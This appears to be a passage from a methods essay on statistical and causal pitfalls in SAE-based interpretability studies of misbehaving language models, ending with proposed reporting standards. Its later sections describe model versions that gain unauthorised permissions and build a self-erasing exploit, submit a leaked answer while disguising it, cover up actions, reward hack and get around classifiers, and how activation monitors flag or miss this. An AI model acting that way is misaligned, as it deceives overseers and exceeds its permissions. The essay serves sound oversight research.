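*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* names further problems that correction can't solve. The best available explanation may fit badly, several incompatible explanations may fit equally well, or the researchers may have measured something other than what they claim.

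### Counting the hidden choices

A search usually involves more tests than there are latents. Suppose a team tries every combination of four layers, three ways of combining token scores, five firing thresholds and two SAEs. That makes 120 analyses of 32,768 latents each, or about 3.9 million tests. Correcting for this many tests is practical, as calculated above, but readers can do it only if the team reports how many analyses it tried.

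Some choices are hard to count. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a tool that compares two sets of texts. The tool takes the 200 latents whose frequency differs most between the sets, keeps those with a difference above 0.03, and has a language model condense them into distinct hypotheses. Other cutoffs would also be reasonable, and the final wording of a hypothesis may not match any single tested latent.

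*Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* is unusually open about such choices. The researchers fine-tuned a Llama and a Qwen model on bad medical advice and measured the average shift in activations just before the model's answer. They ranked 131,072 latents per layer by how closely each one's direction matched this shift, and kept the top 200. They chose layer 11 for Llama and layer 15 for Qwen after seeing which layers' latents most affected multiple-choice answers. Claude described what the latents responded to and rated their relevance to misalignment. Finally, the researchers picked ten latents per model by hand.

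The Llama latents are unlikely to have ranked highly by chance alone. Their cosine similarities with the shift range from 0.079 to 0.134, while the best of 131,072 random directions in a space with the same number of dimensions would typically reach about 0.07. Comparing against random directions is lenient, because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. The study's own comparison, with 100 randomly chosen latents, is even more lenient, because the researchers had picked the ten from among the 200 latents that best matched the shift.

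After a reader asked in the comments whether another fine-tuning run would produce the same latents, one of the researchers fine-tuned each model with three random seeds and compared the lists of 200. Llama's three lists had 145 latents in common and Qwen's had 158, while chance would give almost none. All ten of the selected Llama latents were on all three lists. Five of the selected Qwen latents were on all three, and nine were on at least two.

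The seed check is good evidence that the latents weren't an accident of one training run. It doesn't test the other choices, such as the medical dataset, the prompts or the cut-off of 200. It also doesn't explain why the selected Llama latents rose after training on good advice too. A latent that rises after any fine-tuning would appear on every seed's list.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, August 2026) found that analytic choices can matter far more than random seeds. It studied circuit discovery, the search for a small set of connections inside a model that accounts for a behaviour. The model was GPT-2 small, and the task was to complete a sentence with the right person's name. Mahale took options for seven analytic choices from published implementations and registered the plan before running the main analysis. Of the 15,840 combinations of these options, 7,561 produced a circuit. A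 fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about its size and location in the network.

Two randomly chosen analyses gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41% of analyses) placed the behaviour in early layers, and the next most common (28%) placed it in late layers. Fixing the seed, which determined the sample of prompts, lowered this rate only to 73.1%, while fixing the metric used to evaluate circuits lowered it to 59.4%.

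Much of the disagreement was about size. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and ignored size in the statements, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed about location. Random circuits of the same sizes disagreed 38% of the time, so the method does better than chance, but two competent analysts could easily publish contradictory accounts. These percentages apply to one small model and one task, and more than half of the surviving analyses used the same metric. Because the percentages concern circuits, they don't estimate how unstable SAE features are.

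However, the design would transfer easily. A team could recalculate its feature's AUROC for every defensible combination of layer, pooling rule and threshold, and publish the whole range so that readers know if the feature works only at one layer with one threshold.

### Inflated effects and untouched data

A correction helps to decide whether an association exists, but the top-scoring feature's measured effect will usually still be too large. Suppose 100 latents each fire in 30% of all cases, and a team tests them on 20 cases. If the latents fire independently of one another, the one that fires most often will typically fire in about 11 of the 20. The team would report a TPR of 55% for that latent, but would measure about 30% on the next batch of cases.

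Irrelevant signals can score well for the same reason. If a team tests 32,768 independent irrelevant signals, without tied scores, on ten cases and ten controls, there is about an even chance that the best AUROC is at least 0.98. The best would typically be about 0.73 with 50 of each and 0.57 with 500 of each. On new data, each signal would average 0.5.

Double dipping is statisticians' term for using the same data to choose a question and to answer it. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026) traces warnings about it to the 1940s and quotes the statistician Leo Breiman, who in 1992 called it "a quiet scandal in the statistical community".

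*Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (2026) reports how large this inflation was for classifiers that detect Parkinson's disease from blood measurements. The AUROC was 0.998 when the researchers chose the 50 most predictive measurements using all the patients, including those in the test folds, and 0.711 when they chose them using only the training patients. Filtering by variance, which ignores the diagnosis, caused no inflation even when it used all the patients.

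The effect is often much smaller. In *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026), choosing features before splitting the data raised the AUROC by only 0.019 on average across eight ordinary tabular datasets. The effect was probably smaller there because inflation grows with the number of candidate features and shrinks with the number of independent observations. A search for deception features, with tens of thousands of latents and perhaps a few dozen cases, is closer to the blood study.

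The most reliable remedy is to test the chosen feature on data that played no part in the search. *The random analyst* (2026) explains that the lucky fluctuations that led to the selection then don't carry over into the final evaluation. Before opening the new data, the team should write down the SAE, the layer, the latent, the expected direction of the effect, the pooling rule and the threshold. The new transcripts should come from new prompts, and the team should calculate the reported TPR, FPR and odds ratio from those transcripts alone.

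The confirmation sample can be small if the effect is large. Suppose the team carries one latent forward, and it fires in 8 of 10 new cases and 2 of 10 new controls. The one-sided exact p-value is about 0.012, which is too large for a search over thousands of latents but passes the 5% limit for a single test. If the team had carried five latents forward, the Bonferroni limit would be 0.01 and this result would fail.

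The latent's name also needs to be tested on separate data. Carlson has a language model describe each discovered latent from examples, then tests the description on held-back texts. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) uses 60% of its data to train the SAEs, 20% to assign concepts to latents and 20% to test whether removing a latent specifically harms the prediction of its concept. All 16 of its deliberately meaningless features failed the concept test, but the removal test supported only 45% of the latents strongly associated with a concept.

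Untouched data can serve this purpose only once. If the chosen latent fails and the team tries the next one on the same transcripts, those transcripts become part of the search. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) measured a mild version of this problem on 2,047 datasets. Choosing the best of ten classifier configurations by test score gave an AUROC 0.040 higher on average than choosing one at random. Some of that gain may be real, because some configurations are better than others, but the test score can't show how much.

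## Does an association show that the feature drives the behaviour?

A feature can be associated with misbehaviour because it helps cause the misbehaviour, because it responds to misbehaviour already under way, or because something in the prompt causes both. For example, a deadline in the prompt might activate a feature for time pressure and also lead the model to lie through other parts of the network. The feature would then predict lying, but switching it off would not change how often the model lies. Matched pairs of responses to the same prompt rule out differences between prompts as the explanation, but the feature could still be responding to the lie.

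Neuroscientists have the same problem. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes research on human vision in which scientists could decode an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorised the object.

### Ablation and steering

To test whether a feature drives a behaviour, researchers change the feature and see whether the behaviour changes. Let $x$ be an activation vector, $f_j(x)$ the value of latent $j$, and $d_j$ the direction that the SAE adds to its reconstruction when the latent is active. The two usual interventions are

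$$x_{\text{ablated}} = x - f_j(x)\,d_j, \qquad x_{\text{steered}} = x + c\,d_j.$$

Ablation removes the latent's contribution or, in a common variant, replaces it with its average. Steering adds the latent's direction multiplied by a chosen number $c$, which can be negative. The model then completes its computation from the altered activations.

Ablation shows whether the behaviour depends on the feature at its natural strength. Steering with a positive $c$ shows whether more of the feature can produce the behaviour, even where the latent would normally be inactive. A feature can pass the steering test and fail the ablation test if the model usually misbehaves for some other reason.

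A feature can contribute to a behaviour even if ablating it leaves the behaviour unchanged. Hu and colleagues note that later components can partly compensate when researchers ablate attention heads, which move information between tokens. An intervention that does change the behaviour still leaves open what the feature does. Steering with a "deception" latent might increase false statements because the latent represents an intention to deceive, or because it disrupts the model's recall of facts.

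### A truth probe and the features behind it

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested this on something close to deception. They instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to judge factual statements incorrectly, and studied an existing probe for detecting truth. They ranked 16,384 SAE latents twice, once by how closely each latent's direction matched the probe's weights and once by how strongly a small change in the latent would shift the model's preference between "True" and "False". Only 22 latents were in the top 200 of both rankings, though chance would give about two.

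Ablating 16 latents that ranked high on both lists reversed 13% of the model's answers, and ablating 54 reversed 27%. Latents that ranked high only for the probe reversed about 6%, and random latents 1%. When the researchers ranked latents on half the data and tested them on the other half, shared latents reversed 12.2% of answers, probe-only latents 8.5% and random latents 1.0%, so the shared latents still had an advantage, though a smaller one.

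The 1% is a lenient comparison because most SAE latents are zero on any given token, so ablating a random set removes very little. Ablating the random sets barely changed the model's next-token probabilities, while ablating the shared set changed them noticeably. The latents that ranked high only for the probe are a stricter control, but the ranking ignored how active they were. When Tiwari and colleagues chose 16 latents by both their activity and their match with the probe, ablating them reversed 17.6% of answers.

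The reversals also didn't make the model honest. In a test on 800 statements, ablating 16 shared latents changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. When the model was instructed to answer incorrectly, its accuracy was 40%, and ablation did not raise it. The latents therefore influence which word the model chooses, but the experiment doesn't show that they control whether it deceives.

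### Predicting the effect of an intervention

A researcher who has the model's weights can estimate the effect of many interventions without running each one. Let $F(x)$ be the output of interest, such as the log-probability of an answer, and let $\Delta(x)$ be the change that an intervention makes to the activations. For small changes, the average effect is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(x)^\top \nabla F(x)\big],$$

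where the gradient $\nabla F(x)$ measures how sensitive the output is to each activation. Researchers call this estimate the intervention's attribution. One backward pass, the calculation also used to train networks, gives the gradient for a prompt.

In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) compared attributions with predictions based on association in GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with a sparse autoencoder. They selected latents on 7,063 prompts and evaluated them on another 1,755. The eleven tasks included naming capitals, finding antonyms and adding numbers. None involved misbehaviour, so the results concern the method and not deception features.

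For each latent, a linear probe was fitted to predict the output from the latent's score on the last token. The probe's slope was then used to predict the effect of ablating the latent. Among ablations that had any effect, the gradient predicted the direction of the effect correctly in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model, and the probe did so in 17% to 35%.

The probe's figures look worse than guessing because it predicts no change when the latent is inactive on the last token, and Guo and colleagues count that as a wrong direction. Correlations with the actual effects are a fairer comparison, and these ranged from 0.57 to 0.97 for the gradient and from −0.05 to 0.42 for the probe. Probes that averaged over the prompt's tokens mostly avoided predicting no change, but their predictions still had the opposite sign to the attribution for 16% to 54% of latents.

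The probes also overestimated effect sizes. For latents chosen for their large probe slopes, the typical slope was 130 to 400 times the effect of a small steering step.

A latent ranked highly by association can affect the output less than one ranked far lower. In an example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 34.9% as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the latent that an association-based score ranked first of 39 raised this to 35.3%, while ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it to 40.3%. They chose this example afterwards as an illustration, using a rule that required a contrast between the methods, so it doesn't show how often such reversals occur.

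### Why more statistics may not help

Guo and colleagues also prove that recorded activations and outputs generally cannot determine what an intervention would do. The recordings show only how the output changes along the directions in which the activations varied across the prompts. An intervention can push the activations in other directions.

Take two prompts with activations $x_1$ and $x_2$, and a direction $v$ at right angles to the line between them. Now imagine a second network with the output

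$$F_t(x) = F(x) + t\,v^\top(x-x_1).$$

The extra term is zero for both prompts, so the two networks give identical data, and no odds ratio, AUROC or probe based on that data can distinguish them. But if $v$ has length 1, steering by $c$ along $v$ changes the second network's output by an extra $ct$, where $t$ could be any positive or negative number.

The same argument works for more prompts if the intervention's average push lies partly outside the directions in which their activations vary. In the study's evaluation, nearly all of the typical steering push lay outside those directions, partly because the researchers analysed prompts in groups of at most eleven, whose activations can vary in at most ten directions. With more varied prompts, less of the push might lie outside. Researchers with access to the model can avoid the problem by computing gradients or running the intervention.

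The choice of method also affects which features researchers pick. Guo and colleagues used attribution to choose sets of up to ten latents and ablated them on held-out prompts. Ablating these sets had a larger average effect than ablating sets chosen by correlation in all 28 combinations of model and task, and a larger average effect than ablating sets chosen by the difference in group means in 24 of the 28. They specified this comparison after seeing their overall results, and a larger effect is not necessarily a more useful one.

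### Attribution on misaligned answers

Dupre la Tour and Mossing's OpenAI study applied attribution to misbehaviour, using the matched pairs of good and bad completions described earlier. One set came from the model trained on inaccurate health information and the other from the model that wrongly endorsed users' beliefs. For latent $i$ at prompt token $t$, they calculated

$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t\cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t-\bar a)\cdot d_i\big).$$

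$a_t$ is the activation, $\bar a$ is its average over many prompts, and $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss. The loss is high when the model assigns the completion a low probability. The score is large when the latent's direction is unusually active and makes the completion more likely. They averaged the scores over the prompt, subtracted the good completion's score from the bad one's, and averaged the differences over pairs.

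They kept the 100 latents with the largest differences in attribution and tested each by steering. They tried to reduce the bad behaviour in the misaligned model and to produce it in a separate, aligned model. GPT-5 graded the new completions. For comparison, they ran the same tests on the 100 latents whose activity differed most between the two models. In both case studies, the attribution list contained more latents that could steer the behaviour, and the average change was larger. The lists also differed in their source data, because the attribution list came from pairs of completions by a single model and the activity list came from two different models.

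The same latent ranked first by attribution in both case studies. Steering with it also produced more bad behaviour than steering with any other tested latent, raising misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. The 53% must be in percentage points, since the model showed no misalignment before steering. Dupre la Tour and Mossing plot the typical range for random latents, which is a useful control, but in the text they don't report how many latents fell outside that range or how many completions they graded per latent. Picking the strongest of so many latents also tends to inflate its measured effect.

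This latent, named "provocative", is most active on political argument. Steering with it produces aggressive text, often with violent or extreme rhetoric. A grader could mark such text as misaligned because of its tone. The 53% therefore shows that the latent can produce text GPT-5 considers misaligned, but not that the original model's misaligned answers depend on it. Suppressing the latent in that model would test this dependence more directly.

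### Can reading features reveal a cause?

Researchers often infer what causes a behaviour by reading a model's features without changing them. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), a project by Anthropic and its fellows programme, tested how well this works. Its system, CHIVE, samples 30 responses to each prompt and looks for unexpected behaviour. An AI agent then edits the prompt, samples 30 new responses to each edited version and measures how often the behaviour occurs.

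In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred in only 1 of 30. The original names evidently caused most of the errors. A prompt edit like this identifies a cause in the text, but it changes many features at once, so it doesn't show which of them drives the behaviour.

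The researchers used 1,294 such edits to test interpretability tools. A predictor model read the transcript and estimated the probability that an edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. The researchers set the correct answer to yes if the measured change was at least 50 points and no if it was at most 15, and they excluded edits with effects in between. Some predictors could also use one of three tools that read Gemma's activations: an SAE with text descriptions of its latents, or one of two kinds of model trained to explain activations in words.

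| AUROC of the predictions | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle (answers questions) | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder (writes descriptions) | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved the predictions. For Opus 4.8, Karvonen and colleagues also varied the number of tool calls and tokens read. The change in AUROC stayed between −0.012 and +0.004, and every 95% interval included zero. The tools' output usually described both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the link between them. Among 479 edits that changed the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly stated the causal link for three.

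The result is limited because most of the behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes, and deception might have a clearer internal representation. The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier tests on models fine-tuned to hide a quirk. The predictors also weren't allowed to ablate or steer, because that could have come close to running the experiment they were supposed to predict.

Still, the test bears directly on how companies describe their models. In their summary for Anthropic's blog, Karvonen and colleagues discuss system card claims, such as the claim that a model viewed its bypass of permissions as legitimate. This is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the permissions had it viewed doing so as illegitimate, which is a causal claim. They recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as only "suggestive evidence". They also note that most system card case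 studies lack a comparison with what a reader could infer from the transcript alone.

### What a causal claim must add

Researchers should report the size of an intervention relative to the feature's natural activity. Guo and colleagues steered latents up and down by their highest observed activation, and the model's preferred first answer token changed in 5% to 22% of cases, depending on the model. At five times that amount, it changed in 30% to 68% of cases, and the gradient's prediction was badly off for most of these latents. An effect that appears only at five times the natural maximum is weak evidence of what the feature does in ordinary use. Tiwari and colleagues report that ablating the shared latents removed 5.7% of the activation vector's length on average, which helps readers judge whether the edit was grossly disruptive.

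The controls should receive an edit of the same size, at the same tokens, as the feature being tested. Editing random directions shows how much the behaviour changes under any disturbance of that size. Editing other latents that are about as active on the same prompts is a harder test, because it pushes the model in directions it uses. If the claim is that a deception latent matters more than its topic, the controls should include latents for that topic.

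The report should also give the number of prompts and samples per prompt. With 30 responses before an intervention and 30 after it, and rates near 50%, the 95% interval for the change extends about 25 percentage points either way. More prompts make the average more precise, but the report should also show how the effect varies between prompts. If steering raises lying by 20 points on average, it could raise it by 20 points on every prompt, or by 50 points on 60% of prompts while lowering it by 25 on the rest.

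*An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* describes a steering experiment in which the average rose smoothly while a substantial fraction of examples moved in the opposite direction. In another experiment, an SAE feature seemed important for a sentence-completion task as a whole but was involved in only one variant of the sentences.

Researchers should also check whether the intervention damages other abilities. In Tiwari and colleagues' study, every output remained a valid "True" or "False", but a model that answered "False" to everything would also pass that check. If ablating a feature halves the rate of lies, the team should run the same ablation on ordinary factual questions, coding tasks and long conversations. Without those tests, they can't rule out that the model lies less only because it has become less capable.

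### When an association is enough

A monitor can use a feature that predicts misbehaviour without causing it, just as a smoke detector works because smoke reliably accompanies fire. Guo and colleagues likewise consider association scores useful for finding candidate features, and object only to claims about what an intervention would do. A company that only wants to select transcripts for review can rely on a feature that is a by-product of lying, provided that the feature's TPR and FPR hold up on new data.

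The association also has to hold when the model or its use changes. A latent that tracks deadline pressure may stop predicting lies when the model starts to lie for other reasons. Further training could also weaken the signal without reducing the misbehaviour. Tiwari and colleagues' ablations give a small example of how a probe's reading can change without a matching change in behaviour. Removing the probe-only latents shifted the reading by 24%, compared with 5% for the shared latents, but reversed fewer answers. A monitor therefore needs retesting after each update, whether or not its feature has a causal role.

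A feature that drives misbehaviour may still be a poor way to detect it. The "provocative" latent steers models strongly, but it is most active on political argument, so a monitor based on it might flag many harmless political conversations.

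## What should a complete report contain?

A reporting standard lists the facts that authors should publish so that readers can judge a study. Medicine has several, and four cover designs that resemble a feature study.

### Standards from medicine

STROBE (2007) covers observational studies, including case-control studies like Doll and Hill's. Researchers who follow it explain how they found their cases and controls, why they chose those controls, how they determined the sample size and how many people remained at each stage. They give estimates with confidence intervals, before and after adjusting for other factors. Nearly all of this applies to feature studies, where the controls come from a checkpoint, a set of prompts and an elicitation method, and the dropouts include transcripts without a clear verdict from the judge.

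STREGA (2009) extends STROBE to studies that look for genetic variants associated with a disease, so its additions deal with large searches. It recommends that researchers explain how they limited false positives, summarise results for all the variants they examined, not only the strongest, and state whether a finding is new or a replication. It also recommends that they explain how they handled related participants, whose data are not independent, much as outputs from the same prompt are not.

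STARD (2015) covers studies that compare a diagnostic test with a reference standard, such as a biopsy. Under it, researchers publish the full table of test results against diagnoses, state whether they fixed the cut-off in advance, and report whether the people reading the test knew the diagnosis. They also describe which other conditions the people without the disease had. For a feature, researchers would similarly sort the controls into categories such as honest mistakes, fiction about deception, and ordinary traffic.

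TRIPOD+AI (2024) covers models that predict a diagnosis or a later outcome, including machine-learning models. Researchers who follow it describe the data used to build the model separately from the data used to evaluate it, and specify the model fully enough for others to apply it. They also report calibration, such as whether about 20% of patients with a predicted risk of 20% go on to have the outcome. Calibration matters for a probe only if researchers present its scores as probabilities.

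### Standards for AI evaluations

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, drew up 28 reporting criteria after consulting 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies. The first version of STREAM covers benchmarks that test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, but much of it would apply to feature studies almost unchanged. Developers should name the exact model version, give the number of test items and explain how they chose any subset. If they used a language model as a grader, they should describe its instructions and how well it agreed with human graders. They should report results with intervals and a comparison such as human performance, and either give results under other test conditions or state that they tried none.

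Two further criteria are less common in interpretability work and would improve it more. Developers should state which results would count against their conclusion, and whether they decided this before running the test. When they show an example, they should also say whether it is representative. Readers often see interpretability findings as a few annotated transcripts, and they can't tell whether these are typical or the best of thousands unless the developers say so.

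*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents software that collects published benchmark results and shows which details are missing, to avoid giving developers another form to fill in. It covers 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce the result. For 98.2% of model and benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% about half the time.

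Evaluation Cards also trace each score from a family of benchmarks down to one metric on one part of one benchmark. A report could give each feature result a similar path: checkpoint, layer, SAE, latent, pooling rule, threshold and statistic. Readers could then see whether two claims about a model's "deception feature" concern the same latent.

No established standard appears to exist for interpretability claims. Reuel and colleagues compare their system with 15 earlier formats and tools on six properties, none of which concerns a model's internals. The grading of evidence by Lamsiyah and colleagues, described earlier, comes closest, but it ranks studies and doesn't list what they should report. None of the six standards covers how researchers found and named a feature, whether they induced the misbehaviour, whether they read the feature before or after the misbehaviour began, or how strongly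 they steered the model.

### A minimum reporting table

The table below combines the items from these standards that apply here with the problems described in earlier sections. No journal, company or regulator has adopted it. Each column is one of the five claims people make when they say a feature "predicts" misbehaviour. "Yes" means readers can't judge the claim without the item, and "useful" means the item helps but they can judge the claim without it.

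| Item | Fired in these episodes | More active in cases | Separates cases from controls | Forecasts in ordinary use | Causes the misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim type and exact signal (checkpoint, layer, latent or probe, tokens read) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Population sampled | Useful | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Base rate | No | No | No | Yes | With and without the edit |
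| Case and control counts, by source | Episodes only | Yes | Yes | Yes | Outputs with and without the edit |
| Number of independent prompts and models | Useful | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Labelling rule and label error | Rule only | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Features and analyses tried | Useful | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Threshold rule | Yes | If there is one | Yes | Yes | No |
| Effect with 95% interval | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, including PPV | Yes, with size of edit |
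| TPR at a stated FPR | No | Useful | Yes | Yes | No |
| Baseline | Useful | Useful | Yes | Yes | Control edits of equal size |
| Held-out result | No | Or a correction for the search | Yes | Yes, on ordinary outputs | If chosen for its effect |

The first column is short so that a team with five incidents and no controls can fill it in and publish, provided it claims only that the feature fired. The base rate is essential only for forecasts and causal claims. In a causal claim, it is used to measure what the edit changed.

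The number of features tried still matters when there is a held-out test, because readers need to know how many went forward to it.

The strongest claim a company makes anywhere, including in its summary, determines which column applies. For example, a careful methods section about associations doesn't support a press release about what the model "knew".

### The Mythos Preview card: monitoring during training

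Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview makes several of the five claims within a few pages. It discloses that the analyses used various early versions of the model, which may not represent the final one.

Section 4.5.2 describes a monitor for the later stages of training, and it worked as follows.

1. An automated pipeline used contrasting pairs of texts to find SAE features for a prepared list of concepts, including deception, unsafe behaviour, distress and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). Staff added features that had stood out in transcripts from other investigations.
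2. Staff periodically sampled training transcripts and calculated each feature's highest activation in each transcript.
3. They flagged a transcript if that maximum was in the 99th percentile relative to a calibration set.
4. A pipeline based on Claude grouped the flagged transcripts. It discarded groups in which the feature had fired for an uninteresting reason, for instance because the model was reading about the concept or writing fiction.
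5. Staff read the most worrying of the remaining groups.

The card gives three examples "out of many more". In one, a "strategic manipulation" feature fired while the model searched the file system for the criteria used to grade its work. In another, features for stealthy investigation and security bypass fired while the model found a way to run commands that its tools didn't provide. In the third, a feature for guilt and shame fired when the model emptied some files that it should have deleted. A bug had left the model without a deletion tool, and emptying the files was a valid solution to the task. It isn't obvious whether this third transcript counts as a case of misbehaviour, and the section has no labelling rule for deciding.

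A percentile rule sets how many transcripts each feature flags, but it doesn't determine how many of those flags are correct. The text of section 4.5 also doesn't give the number of features, so readers can't calculate the overall share of transcripts flagged. If each feature has its own threshold, 50 independent features would together flag about 40% of transcripts like those in the calibration set.

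The most informative missing figure is the number of transcripts in the discarded groups, since these are the feature's false alarms. Anthropic evidently had this number or could have counted it. Suppose the monitor flagged 2,000 transcripts, the pipeline discarded 1,700, and staff confirmed misbehaviour in 60 of the remaining 300. The yield would be 20% for the feature and filter together but only 3% for the feature alone, assuming the discarded groups contained no real cases. Both figures are useful, but reporting only the 20% would make the feature seem more accurate than it is.

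Anthropic presents the examples as case studies and as evidence that such monitoring "can be a useful tool". The examples support a modest version of this claim, because the monitor found transcripts that staff thought worth discussing. They don't show how the monitor compares with a language model reading the same transcripts, or how much it missed. Estimating the misses would require labels for a random sample of unflagged transcripts (see the discussion of verification bias).

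### The Mythos Preview card: destructive actions

Section 4.5.3 comes much closer to a complete report. It concerns destructive actions in coding sessions, such as deleting files without being asked. Staff took real examples from internal use, cut each transcript just before the destructive action, and had the model continue from there many times. They steered the model with vectors for emotions and personality traits. Vectors for being peaceful or relaxed made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Vectors for frustration, paranoia, perfectionism and caution had the opposite effect.

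They also compared activations without steering. On the turns just before a destructive action, the positive emotion vectors were more active, and the negative and cautious ones less active, than on control turns from similar transcripts. Sections 4.5.2 and 4.5.3 are assessed against the reporting standards below. "Not stated" means not stated in the text of section 4.5.

| Item | Monitoring (4.5.2) | Destructive actions (4.5.3) |
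|---|---|---|
| Signals tried | Prepared list plus later additions; number not stated | "Large panel" of vectors and features; number not stated |
| Threshold | 99th percentile; size of calibration set not stated | None needed |
| Cases | Three examples; total not stated | Real transcripts; number not stated |
| Controls | None | Benign turns from similar transcripts; number not stated |
| False alarms | Two kinds described; number not stated | Not applicable |
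| Uncertainty | None | 95% intervals across scenarios |
| Intervention | None | Steering in both directions |

Each control turn came just before the model paused to deliberate, while each case came before a destructive command. The two groups therefore differ in whether the model was about to deliberate as well as in whether it was about to do harm, and more counts wouldn't fix this. The emotion vectors could be tracking deliberation alone, which would fit Anthropic's finding that deliberation makes destructive actions less likely. Adding a third group of turns, taken just before a harmless command with no deliberation, would help separate the two explanations.

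The section also shows why an association doesn't reveal a feature's effect. In one session, the model lacked the credentials to sign a code change and searched for them in the memory of a running process. A feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active during the search. Steering towards this feature strongly reduced the searching, often because the model called the task unsafe and refused. Steering away from it also reduced the searching, because the model used ordinary means instead. A reader who knew only that the feature accompanied the behaviour could easily have guessed the wrong direction for its effect. But these results all come from one transcript, so the intervals measure only the variation between repeated continuations of it, not how results vary across sessions.

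### What the card concludes about concealment

The card's boldest claim comes earlier, in the introduction to the alignment assessment. Features for concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active during a few cover-ups, and Anthropic takes this to indicate that those early versions of the model "were aware their actions were deceptive".

Section 4.5.4 examines two of these transcripts. In one, the model gained permissions it wasn't supposed to have and designed the exploit to disable itself after running. In the other, the model saw an answer it had been told not to look up, because a search was accidentally too broad. It submitted the leaked value and widened the confidence interval to make the answer look less suspicious.

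The second transcript includes a useful control. No concerning features were active when the model wrote the overly broad search, but features for cheating and for having privileged information activated strongly once the answer appeared. This contrast is better evidence than the activation alone, because the task and session stayed the same. However, the text now contained a forbidden answer and the model's written reasoning about how to avoid looking suspicious, and a feature that merely responds to the topic of cheating would probably activate on such text. A stricter comparison would use transcripts in which the model sees a forbidden answer by accident and reports it.

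According to the card, cover-ups occurred in fewer than 0.001% of interactions during internal testing, and automated monitoring found clear ones in fewer than one in a million coding transcripts. Anthropic warns that the rate may be higher elsewhere. These rates count only detected cover-ups, so they also depend on how many the monitoring missed. The card's text does not give the rate at which the concealment features fire when the model conceals nothing.

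The same card shows that Anthropic can produce such a rate. Section 4.5.5 reports how often the model internally represents its situation as a test, measured using a second model that describes activations in words. In simulated safety tests, 7.6% of the model's turns showed some awareness of being tested and another 9.4% were ambiguous. As a control, staff applied the method to 465 transcripts of real internal coding work (about 2,700 turns) and found unspoken awareness in seven turns. That is a rate of 0.3%, with an interval of about 0.1% to 0.5% if we ignore the clustering of turns within transcripts. Anthropic rightly adds that the rate could be higher in real work where more is at stake. Running the concealment features over the same transcripts would have been a natural next step.

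### Do later cards report more?

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) describes much wider monitoring, in which probes ran on every training transcript for most of the later training instead of on periodic samples. It still reports its findings as selected examples, and the text of section 6.4 gives no counts of cases, controls or false alarms. In one example, a probe for boredom "unexpectedly" flagged a transcript in which the model had copied from a reference solution and not mentioned it. The probe may have detected something real, or this may be a coincidence of the kind that always occurs when many probes run on a great many transcripts. To decide, readers would need to know how many probes ran and what else this one flagged.

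The June card reports better on grader awareness, meaning signs that the model is thinking about how its work will be scored. Staff took 50 random tokens from each transcript, had a natural-language autoencoder describe the activations, and used Claude to judge the descriptions. They compared training environments at high and low risk of exploitation, and compared training with real internal use. They also reported that they had tried and failed to measure grader awareness with SAEs, a kind of negative result that is rarely published.

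A monitor that read only the model's written reasoning flagged far fewer transcripts than the autoencoder. The autoencoder might be detecting awareness that doesn't appear in the text, or it might be raising more false alarms. Anthropic acknowledges that the autoencoder's descriptions can be hallucinated and checked them against probes. The probes gave higher readings on the transcripts the autoencoder marked as aware. Because the probes read activations from the same tokens, this agreement makes random hallucination less likely but can't show that the model was reasoning about a grader.

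The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports that fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions involved attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions or, more rarely, to access a service illegitimately. Readers can't compare this rate with the April figures because the behaviours differ and the units changed from "interactions" and coding transcripts to completions. If every card used the same unit and definition, readers could see whether the behaviour is becoming rarer.

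### Objections to a reporting standard

A few incidents can justify raising an alarm, and a company that waited for 100 cases and 1,000 controls might not act until after a disaster. McCaslin and colleagues similarly recommend reporting the maximum score as well as the mean for dangerous capabilities, because one very harmful answer can matter more than a low average.

This is a good reason to publish early, but not to claim more than the incidents show. In the two cover-ups, the transcripts alone were alarming enough to justify action. The features added a claim about the model's awareness, and that claim was less urgent.

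Medicine has a suitable form for early warnings, the case report, in which a doctor describes one patient or a few and makes no claim about frequency or cause. A case report on a feature should explain how the episode came to light and how many others the team examined. It should also give the number of features above the cut-off in the same passage. With invented numbers, it might read:

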